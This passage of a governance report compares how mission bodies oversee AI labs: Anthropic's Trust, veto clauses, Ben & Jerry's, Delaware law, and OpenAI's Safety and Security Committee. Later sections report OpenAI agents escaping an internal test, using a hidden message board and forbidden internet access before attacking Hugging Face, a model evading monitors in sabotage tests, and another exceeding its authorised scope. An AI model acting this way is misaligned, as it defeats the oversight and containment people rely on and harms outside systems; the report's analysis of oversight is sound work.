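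The structure still limits the founders. If the seventh director stays neutral, the founders cannot get a sale of the company or any other contested proposal through the board unless the CEO has a casting vote. They also cannot remove the Trust's three directors through an ordinary stockholder vote. The trustees and the founders can each block many decisions, and each side needs the seventh director's support to pass anything the other opposes.

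### Who can change the Trust's powers

The 2023 design allowed three ways to make important changes to the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been making agreements with directors they had mostly chosen. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow as the Trust's power did. Morley and colleagues call this last method a kind of failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees.

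Critics of the Trust have focused on the failsafe, arguing that if stockholders can rewrite or abolish the Trust, it can do only what they tolerate. Anthropic had published neither the size of the majority required nor the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how realistic an override was. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 contained no way to override the Trust, and it required the Trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

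In 2023, Anthropic had already acknowledged the tension between making the Trust hard to undo and treating it as an experiment. It argued that few people get a structure like this right at the first attempt, so it had designed an amendment process meant to balance durability with flexibility. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and it raised the required majority over time because the stakes would rise too. This is a good argument for having some kind of override, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the required majority is high enough.

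Fried and Reiter worry about mission bodies that investors cannot remove. Fortune (2026) reports that they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of its investors can end the arrangement, though they do not think it resolves the underlying conflict between mission and profit.

The 2026 structure seems to have changed who can use the override. According to thezvi, founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure is very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. Both can be true, since founders and employees are separate parties and seven founders may struggle to persuade thousands of employees.

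How hard it would be depends on the majority required. If, for illustration, the Class F share kept its 50.1% in a vote on the Trust, the founders would need about a third of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds of all votes, about half to reach three-quarters, and about 70% to reach 85%. Their own Class A shares would count towards those totals. The real calculation may differ, since the 50.1% applies to general stockholder matters and Class E stock exists for special ones.

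Founders and employees who hold an override are most likely to want to overrule the Trust when it moves against the leaders they work with, whereas outside investors are most likely to want to when caution becomes expensive. At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped reverse Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could also use their votes to help remove the power the Trust had used. But many of them joined the company because of its mission, and the votes go mainly to those who have pledged stock to charity, so they might refuse to help founders who had abandoned the mission.

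### When Class F ends

Once most of the co-founders have left and their special Class F stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to The Standard. Holders of ordinary voting stock will then choose the directors whom the Trust does not elect. On a board of seven, only two or three seats will come up for election each year.

Companies once commonly used staggered terms like these to fend off hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares might have to wait through several annual elections to fill the three stockholder seats, and would still face four Class T directors. Staggered terms could also restrict the Trust, because under Delaware's default rule stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause. The Trust's freedom to replace its own directors would therefore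 depend on the charter.

The employees' Class E shares expire with the Class F share. The founders and employees would then lose the special votes they could use to overrule the Trust, and the founders would no longer elect three directors who could help them control the nominating committee. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October 2026 the Trust's four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

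Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its Class T stock. If the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But they would not answer to a mission body, and the balancing duty leaves them wide discretion.

The Trust gained a majority of board seats in 2026, but it probably can't replace a majority of directors without the founders' agreement until Class F ends. thezvi expects Class F to end well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the founders will still share control of the board during the years for which they designed the Trust.

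## How do minority seats with vetoes over named safety matters work?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies mainly on minority seats with vetoes. The OpenAI Foundation's vetoes supplement its power to appoint the whole board and do not cover model releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but it is a committee of the nonprofit. When Anthropic's Trust held a minority of seats, it had no right to block a release. The evidence on how this arrangement works therefore comes from other industries.

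### One director and a list of vetoes at U.S. Steel

The US government received a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) defines a golden share as one that gives its holder significant control or a veto over certain decisions. Governments usually keep one when they privatise a strategic company, as Britain did with BAE Systems.

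U.S. Steel's golden share comes close to this arrangement. The government can appoint and remove one independent director, and the company needs the government's written consent for certain decisions listed in its charter. Fortune (2025) reported that these include moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, closing factories, and transferring production or jobs abroad. Some of the vetoes expire; the one on cutting base salaries runs through 2030, according to Newsio (2025). An expiry date makes less sense for a safety veto than for a promise about wages, because later AI models are likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones.

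Spotlight PA (2025) quotes the provision behind this veto, which names Donald J. Trump and requires his consent, or his designee's, whenever he is president. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. In a November 2025 letter, Trump designated William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to use the consent rights, and exercised his right to choose a director. The president of the steelworkers' union complained that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

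A holder with wide discretion can refuse consent for reasons unrelated to the veto's purpose, or trade consent for a favour. A charter can reduce this risk by giving the veto to an institution and stating the grounds on which it may refuse. But the U.S. Steel case is weak evidence of how a private trust would fare. U.S. Steel has reasons beyond its charter to respect the government's veto, because the government can also tax, regulate and prosecute the company. A private trust would have to rely on its veto and the courts.

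### What a usable veto needs

A veto works only if the company has to get consent before it acts. The list of reserved matters therefore needs a trigger, an event that both sides can recognize as requiring consent. "Before any unsafe release" is a poor trigger because the company would judge what is unsafe. "Before anyone outside the company gets access" is better because outsiders can usually establish whether someone has been given access.

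The trust also needs to see the evidence behind a request, including test results that look bad for the company, and to have access to the people who ran the tests. Otherwise it could only approve requests blindly or refuse them, and a trust that refused everything would soon face pressure to give up its veto.

A company will want a deadline for the trust's decision, since it may lose customers while it waits. The deadline should be counted from when the trust has all the evidence, or the company could send too little and wait for the time to expire. Disputes over time and evidence can arise even where the mission body has only a right to be consulted. Unilever had promised to consult Ben & Jerry's independent directors in good faith before it replaced the company's chief executive. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the directors and the Ben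 & Jerry's Foundation allege that Unilever considered the change for months, gave the board four days to respond, and refused to hand over the material it needed. Unilever says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

The parties must also agree on whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counts as consent, a company that sends ten requests in a week may get most of them approved by default. If it counts as refusal, an inattentive trust can delay the company without giving a reason. For dangerous models, refusal is the safer default because the company can recover from a delay more easily than the public can from a harmful release.

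Finally, the trust needs the right to ask a court for an injunction, an order that would stop the release before it happens, and enough money to pay for the lawsuit. Damages would come too late, and they would be of little use to a trust with no economic stake.

### A specimen clause

Many developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A simple veto could build on such a policy:

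> The Company shall not release a model that exceeds a capability threshold in the Company's safety policy unless the Trust consents in writing.

A company could comply with this clause and still delay seeking the trust's consent. Suppose it offers a model to 200 selected customers in March, to 20,000 in April and to everyone in May. If "release" means general availability, the company needs consent only in May, after thousands of people have used the model for weeks.

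Internal use is a larger gap, because a veto over public releases would never apply to a model that the company uses to write its own software. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test before they attacked Hugging Face, so such a veto would not have stopped them.

The company also controls the threshold, because it writes the safety policy. Suppose the policy covers any model that completes at least half of a set of cyberattack exercises, and a new model completes 55%. The company could raise the threshold to 60%, or switch to harder exercises, and the model would no longer need consent. It could also delay testing, since nobody can show that an untested model exceeds the threshold.

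A longer version closes most of these gaps:

> 1. The Company shall not deploy a Covered Model, or let anyone else deploy it, unless the Trust consents in writing.
> 2. To deploy a model means to give anyone outside the Company access to it, to transfer its weights, or to use it inside the Company for any purpose except the tests in Schedule A. Each wider stage of access counts as a new deployment, and so does any change that materially increases the model's capabilities or weakens its safeguards.
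> 3. A Covered Model is any model that reaches a capability threshold in Schedule B. If the Company used more computing power to train a model than Schedule B states, it shall treat the model as a Covered Model until an evaluator the Trust has chosen finds otherwise.
> 4. The Company may change either schedule only if the Trust consents in writing.
> 5. The Trust shall answer within 30 days of receiving the complete test results and any other information it reasonably requests. If it does not answer within that time, it has refused. It may attach conditions, and its consent ends if the Company breaks one.
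> 6. The Trust may ask the Court of Chancery to prevent a breach, at the Company's expense.
> 7. The Company shall make its subsidiaries and successors comply with this clause, and shall not weaken it by amendment, merger or any other means unless the Trust consents in writing.

The weights in the second paragraph are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A plain veto is useless once the trust has consented. The fifth paragraph partly makes up for this by letting the trust attach conditions to its consent, which give it a way to end a deployment that has gone wrong. For example, it could require the company to report any serious incident within two days and suspend access while it investigates.

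The longer clause still has weaknesses. The company could argue that a change was not "material". A test in Schedule A needs no consent, so the schedule would have to include rules for containing the model to guard against another escape like the one at OpenAI. The wide definition of deployment would also produce many requests, and trustees who receive one every few days may start approving them without much study. A shorter list of serious matters might give the trust more influence in practice.

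### What the two seats add

Suppose again that the veto trust appoints two of seven directors. These two cannot win a vote alone, so much of their value comes from what they learn. They receive the board's papers, can question executives, and may hear of a planned release months before the company asks for consent. They can also raise problems outside the veto, such as an underfunded safety team, and try to persuade the two other directors they need for a majority.

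Board seats gave the media company Liberty warning of a plan it opposed at the internet company IAC, but they could not settle what Liberty's contract covered. Liberty had two representatives on IAC's board and claimed a contractual right to consent to a certain kind of spin-off. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re IAC/InterActiveCorp* (2008), IAC's Barry Diller told Liberty's John Malone at a board meeting on 16 January 2008 that he expected to recommend such a spin-off anyway. Malone protested, and both Liberty representatives left. Six days later, Diller and IAC asked a court to rule that the agreements allowed the plan.

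The trust's directors also need protection against the rest of the board. A quorum is four, so the other five directors can meet without the trust's two. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports Ben & Jerry's claim that its parent changed the bylaws to hold board meetings without the independent directors. A charter could require at least one of the trust's directors to attend. They could then block any decision by both staying away, so the charter should let a second meeting go ahead without them after proper notice. It should also let them tell the trust what they learn, since the company might otherwise object that board papers are confidential.

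The veto should belong to the trust rather than to one of its directors. Investors in young companies often combine a board seat with protective provisions, the venture capital term for reserved matters, and sometimes let their director exercise the veto. At Footprint, the company in the *Guilbeau* case, the Class A stock originally had first claim on the proceeds of a sale, at 1.4 times its purchase price. A clause quoted in the Delaware court's opinion barred the company from changing that stock's rights "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" without board approval that included the Class A director's vote.

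The wording was broad, but the protection depended on one director, who owed duties to the whole corporation and allegedly helped recommend the financing that hurt the Class A holders. A stockholder using its own consent right is generally freer to consider only the purpose for which it holds that right.

A trust like Anthropic's, whose share has no economic rights, would have less reason to sell its consent than the investors who held vetoes at Footprint. It could still yield for other reasons, such as wanting to stay on good terms with management.

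### Charter or contract?

A company can put a veto in its charter or in a contract with the veto holder. Delaware's courts and legislature have disagreed since 2024 about how much power a contract can take from a board.

The dispute began at the investment bank Moelis & Company, which Kenneth Moelis took public in 2014 while keeping 96.8% of the votes. He also had an agreement that required the board to get his approval for major moves, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund sued in March 2023, relying on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate code, under which the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise. The Court of Chancery accepted this argument and held the agreement invalid on its face, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions*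 (2026).

The February 2024 decision alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature responded the same year with section 122(18). The section lets a corporation promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not take certain actions without a named person's consent. The contract cannot conflict with the charter or do anything that Delaware law would forbid a charter to do. To sign such a contract, a trust would need to own or be about to acquire at least one share, which is easy to arrange.

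In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The delay mattered because the court considered the agreement voidable at most, not void. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits* explains that a company can never apply a void contract, but can apply a voidable one until somebody challenges it. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the agreement's terms were valid. The court also did not interpret the new statute, which did not apply to lawsuits already under way.

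A trust can therefore obtain a veto by contract today, but the state's highest court neither approved nor limited such contracts in the *Moelis* appeal. Putting the veto in the charter avoids that uncertainty, because section 141(a) itself allows a charter to limit the board's powers. Charters are also public, so anyone can read the consent rights in U.S. Steel's charter. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025) reported, however, that the union still did not know key parts of the wider deal.

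A charter veto is also harder to remove. A board can propose to amend the charter, but section 242(b) gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm that class's special rights, so a trust that owns the only share of its class could block the amendment. Companies do not always hold the separate votes that stockholders believe the law requires. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Robert Garfield v. Boxed, Inc* (2022), a company planned to count two classes together on charter amendments and changed the vote only after a stockholder objected. A careful drafter would write the trust's vote into the charter and extend it to mergers, as the seventh paragraph of the specimen does.

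Neither document solves the problem of timing. A court can cancel shares that a company issued in breach of its charter, but it cannot undo the release of a model once outsiders have copied the weights. The trust can therefore enforce its veto over a release only if it learns of the planned breach and reaches a judge before the model is out.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of blocking

The veto at Ben & Jerry's had far more board seats behind it than two out of seven. The company's 2000 merger agreement with Unilever, which co-founder Ben Cohen filed in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), provided for eleven directors: seven independent directors, two chosen by a firm called Meadowbrook Lane, one chosen by Unilever, and the chief executive. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

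The board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, but only if a majority of directors reasonably decided that the action was inconsistent with the essential integrity of the brand. Unilever kept the final say on the annual business plan and the power to choose the chief executive.

This veto applied to actions by the chief executive and did not mention actions by Unilever. Unilever made its 2022 deal with the Israeli licensee directly, and the board voted five to two to sue. Fortune (2022) reported that Unilever responded, "The deal has already closed." An AI company's veto could have the same flaw if it covered the developer but let a parent or major partner deploy the model.

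The two sides settled that December. According to the foundation's brief, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and agreed that decisions affecting the social mission should have the board's approval. This wording was better for the directors than what they had before, but they allege that Unilever later blocked several public statements, including a call for a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2023. A veto could not help them because it could only stop the company from acting, and they wanted it to speak. They also allege that a Unilever executive told the chief executive, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to dismiss him if he did not. If that is true, the chief executive had good reason to withhold information from the directors, who relied on him for it.

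The later changes to the board's membership did not use the removal procedure in the merger agreement. The directors say Magnum's nine-year term limit amounts to removal. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports Unilever's reply that the limit was a lawful application of the governance rules. Magnum's demand that directors accept its code of conduct has some basis in the merger agreement, which required every director to follow Unilever's code. The directors object that the new code would give Magnum control over their personal phones. Whoever is right, a mission body needs a say over eligibility rules and codes of conduct as well as over removals.

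In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he concluded the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments continue.

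The founders had apparently thought about enforcement. When they announced the sale, Food Online (2000) reported that two directors would be able to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense. These may have been the Meadowbrook directors, since the merger agreement created two of them. If so, the independent directors held the veto, but the Meadowbrook directors held the right to enforce it. The specimen clause avoids this split by giving both rights to the trust.

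Magnum gives a different account of the conflict. It accuses the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of abusive conduct and fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026), and she is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. Ben & Jerry's added three independent directors in August 2026 (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026). By late October the independent board had five members, and the founders were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give shares to its employees. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale. Cohen said that all he could do was try to build public pressure on Magnum to let the company go (Reuters, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*).

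## How does a mission committee work?

OpenAI has given a mission committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the power to stop an unsafe release, as a veto holder could. The SSC can also order the company to take particular precautions. The strength of any such committee depends on which board created it, who can change its members, what it may order and what management tells it.

A company's board can create a safety committee by delegating some of its powers. Management must then obey the committee as it would the board, but a majority of the board can usually replace the committee's members or take the powers back. A committee of an outside nonprofit is better protected from the company's board, but it has no automatic authority over the company. It needs a contract, a charter provision or the nonprofit's voting power to enforce its decisions.

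### From review group to oversight committee

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, when the nonprofit's board still ran the whole business. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that this came weeks after OpenAI's top safety executive resigned and the company effectively disbanded his team. The committee's announced task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days and report its recommendations to the full board. Its leaders included Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to review safeguards for which he was responsible.

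That September, Peters reported in The Verge that the SSC would become an independent "Board oversight committee", as the committee had recommended. Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Along with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

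### What the committee may order

In October 2025 the business became a PBC with its own board, so the committee could no longer rely on the nonprofit's direct control. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the SSC stayed in the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and kept the authority the nonprofit's board had granted it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The Foundation and the company were also to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require any precaution up to halting the release of a model or AI system, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

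OpenAI cannot avoid the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) oversight by raising its own thresholds. The committee can also choose a milder measure than a halt, such as more testing or a launch to fewer customers, so it can act more easily before a danger is certain.

Some of the wording is ambiguous. An approval right suggests that the company must ask first, while a power to require precautions lets it go ahead until the committee steps in. The agreement names halting a release as the strongest measure, and it is less clear whether the committee could also stop a training run or an internal test. Its responsibility for development suggests that it could, but the contract probably settles this. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract but the public does not, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not revealed whether it is still in place. The group has also asked OpenAI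 to release the 2024 resolution.

### Who sits on it

The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members. The agreement restricts only the choice of chair, who must be a Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't require similar notice for a change of members. The Foundation's board could therefore weaken the committee without giving notice by appointing people less inclined to use its powers.

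For most of the SSC's first year in the new structure, Kolter was its only member who did not also serve on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second such member, Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

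In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Someone who joins with these views seems unlikely to accept a release just because management recommends it. But he and Kolter are the only members without a second set of duties to the company.

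### The mission-only duty

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group PBC's charter suspends its directors' ordinary duty to balance different interests. It requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule applies to SSC members when they act for the committee.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help its users carry out serious cyberattacks, and that two more months of work on safeguards would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $3 billion against the danger and reasonably decide either way. OpenAI's charter requires its directors to ignore the lost sales. If they delay the release, a stockholder who sues them for neglecting profit should therefore lose.

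Directors can still consider commercial interests if they see them as serving the mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors, or to earn the revenue that pays for safety research. The rule doesn't forbid this reasoning, and a court would struggle to distinguish it from an ordinary concern for profit.

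The duty also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which OpenAI has not publicly explained. Not For Private Gain wants to know, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It is also unclear how the duty applies to executives. The California agreement describes the duty as binding the company's directors and the SSC's members. Altman is both a director and chief executive, but he may be acting only as chief executive when he approves a release.

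### From the advisory group to the SSC

Most release decisions start well below the committee. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Under this policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability and whether its safeguards are good enough. According to Stokel-Walker, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The SSC can then intervene.

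By that point the company's staff have chosen the tests and interpreted the results, and the chief executive may have committed to a launch. A few part-time directors will usually find it easier to ask for more evidence than to overrule everyone who has worked on the model.

This fits Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the SSC had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or data before a "final review" had delayed a model. The phrase "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before launch, which is closer to an approval right than to a power to object afterwards.

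Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback. Management may have accepted its authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee had used its powers. A harder test would be an order to halt a product that the chief executive was determined to launch, but Kolter did not describe one in his testimony.

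### The committee's record in 2026

The SSC's publicly documented role in the events of summer 2026 began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC. It also said it was tightening its research infrastructure, even though this slowed research somewhat, and regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) again that the SSC was overseeing the review. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

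In these statements the committee supervises a review and receives briefings. OpenAI does not describe it as ordering anything.

OpenAI presented the other main decisions of that summer as the company's own. They concerned Astra, a more capable model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer.

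On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were strong enough for release.

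OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company reported that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. It seems natural for a safety committee to consider whether to release a model that behaves better in most tests but is harder to monitor. OpenAI did not mention the SSC in either announcement.

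Later that month the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said it did this "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists both decisions among the company's own precautions, though it also gives the SSC a general role in overseeing safety determinations.

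The published accounts attribute every pause to management, but the committee may have done more than they show. It could have pressed for the pauses in private or approved Astra's release. Managers may also postpone a launch themselves because they know a committee can stop it.

Who can end a pause may depend on who ordered it. Management can restart a training run that it stopped by choice, unless the SSC's approval right covers the restart. If the committee ordered the stop, the company would presumably need the committee's agreement to resume.

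### What the committee hears

Kolter, as chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The company must give him everything it regularly shares with its board, and any additional information it gives the board about AI safety and security. These rights are generous, but they don't entitle him to information that the board hasn't received.

The warnings before the Hugging Face attack may never have reached OpenAI's board. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know that the message board existed or understand how much the agents were communicating. If those leaders did not know, the board probably did not either,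 and Kolter could have attended every meeting without hearing about the message board.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would have helped in July, when tests resumed after the agents had crashed an internal server. The company did not say whether any of these alerts would go to the SSC.

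The committee also relies on the company's researchers to tell it what a model can do. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Two months later, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and two other safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press and said they had not knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. This is their account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for dismissing them. Even so, a committee without its own investigators depends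 heavily on employees speaking freely.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If those evaluators could report directly to the SSC, the committee would have a source of information that management did not control.

### Criticism and response

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update graded OpenAI on each of its commitments to the attorneys general. It rated the SSC's power to halt releases "compliant" because of Kolter's testimony. It could only presume compliance on the approval right, since OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract. It rated the mission-only duty "potentially noncompliant", mainly because OpenAI had continued its cyber tests despite the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

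The last grade is hard to confirm. Employees can make a serious safety mistake without any director having put profit first. Records of what the directors knew and discussed could show whether any did, but they are private. The group argues more convincingly that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the SSC had any say in the decision to continue testing. Not For Private Gain also doubts that a committee of part-time directors can oversee a company of OpenAI's size without dedicated staff. It has asked OpenAI to publish figures for the money, people and technology available to the committee.

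Its other main criticism concerns the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025. The framework does not reflect the division between the nonprofit and the PBC, or the SSC's power to require precautions. It also set no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical before adding them, so in the group's view it was improvising the safeguards. The SSC could still have demanded more, since its power does not depend on the framework, but it had no agreed standard for judging the company's proposals.

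OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this problem on 18 August, when it announced that it would rewrite the framework and add new safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for the announcement but objected that the revision should have come before a serious incident rather than after one.

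The update also criticised OpenAI for not yet naming a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September filled that position, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from November 2026, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. The appointment matters more for the SSC than that ratio suggests, because the small committee has gained a second member who knows the subject well and does not sit on the company's board.

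### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's equivalent is part of the company's board. A Reuters report on the company's prospectus, carried by KSL, names Vas Narasimhan, one of the Trust's appointees, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, as members.

Narasimhan and Liddell can vote on Anthropic's board, whereas Kolter and Christiano can only observe OpenAI's. If Narasimhan and Liddell agree that a model is dangerous, they need two more of Anthropic's seven directors for a majority. They can use the committee's work to persuade colleagues who have studied the evidence less closely.

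Anthropic's directors are in a weaker position in other ways. They work under the ordinary balancing duty, so they may weigh lost revenue against a danger. A board majority could normally remove Narasimhan from the committee, though not from the board. OpenAI's SSC has some protection against being weakened, because the company's directors can change its members only when acting as the Foundation's board, and the Foundation must notify California before reducing the committee's authority.

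The Reuters report does not mention any power for Anthropic's committee to halt a release. If the committee can only advise, it would have to take an urgent concern to the full board, where a tied vote would let the release go ahead. The committee might not get that far, because it has two members and either could block a recommendation by disagreeing with the other.

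## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how would each form have performed?

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three ran the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

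The board was able to dismiss Altman because several other directors had left in quick succession. Sutskever explained this under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong). He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures left six directors, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

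### What directors say they were not told

Toner says she learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She said this in a 2024 interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), and repeated it under oath in 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that she gave it as one example of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

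Other episodes concerned GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, also testified about the India test, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

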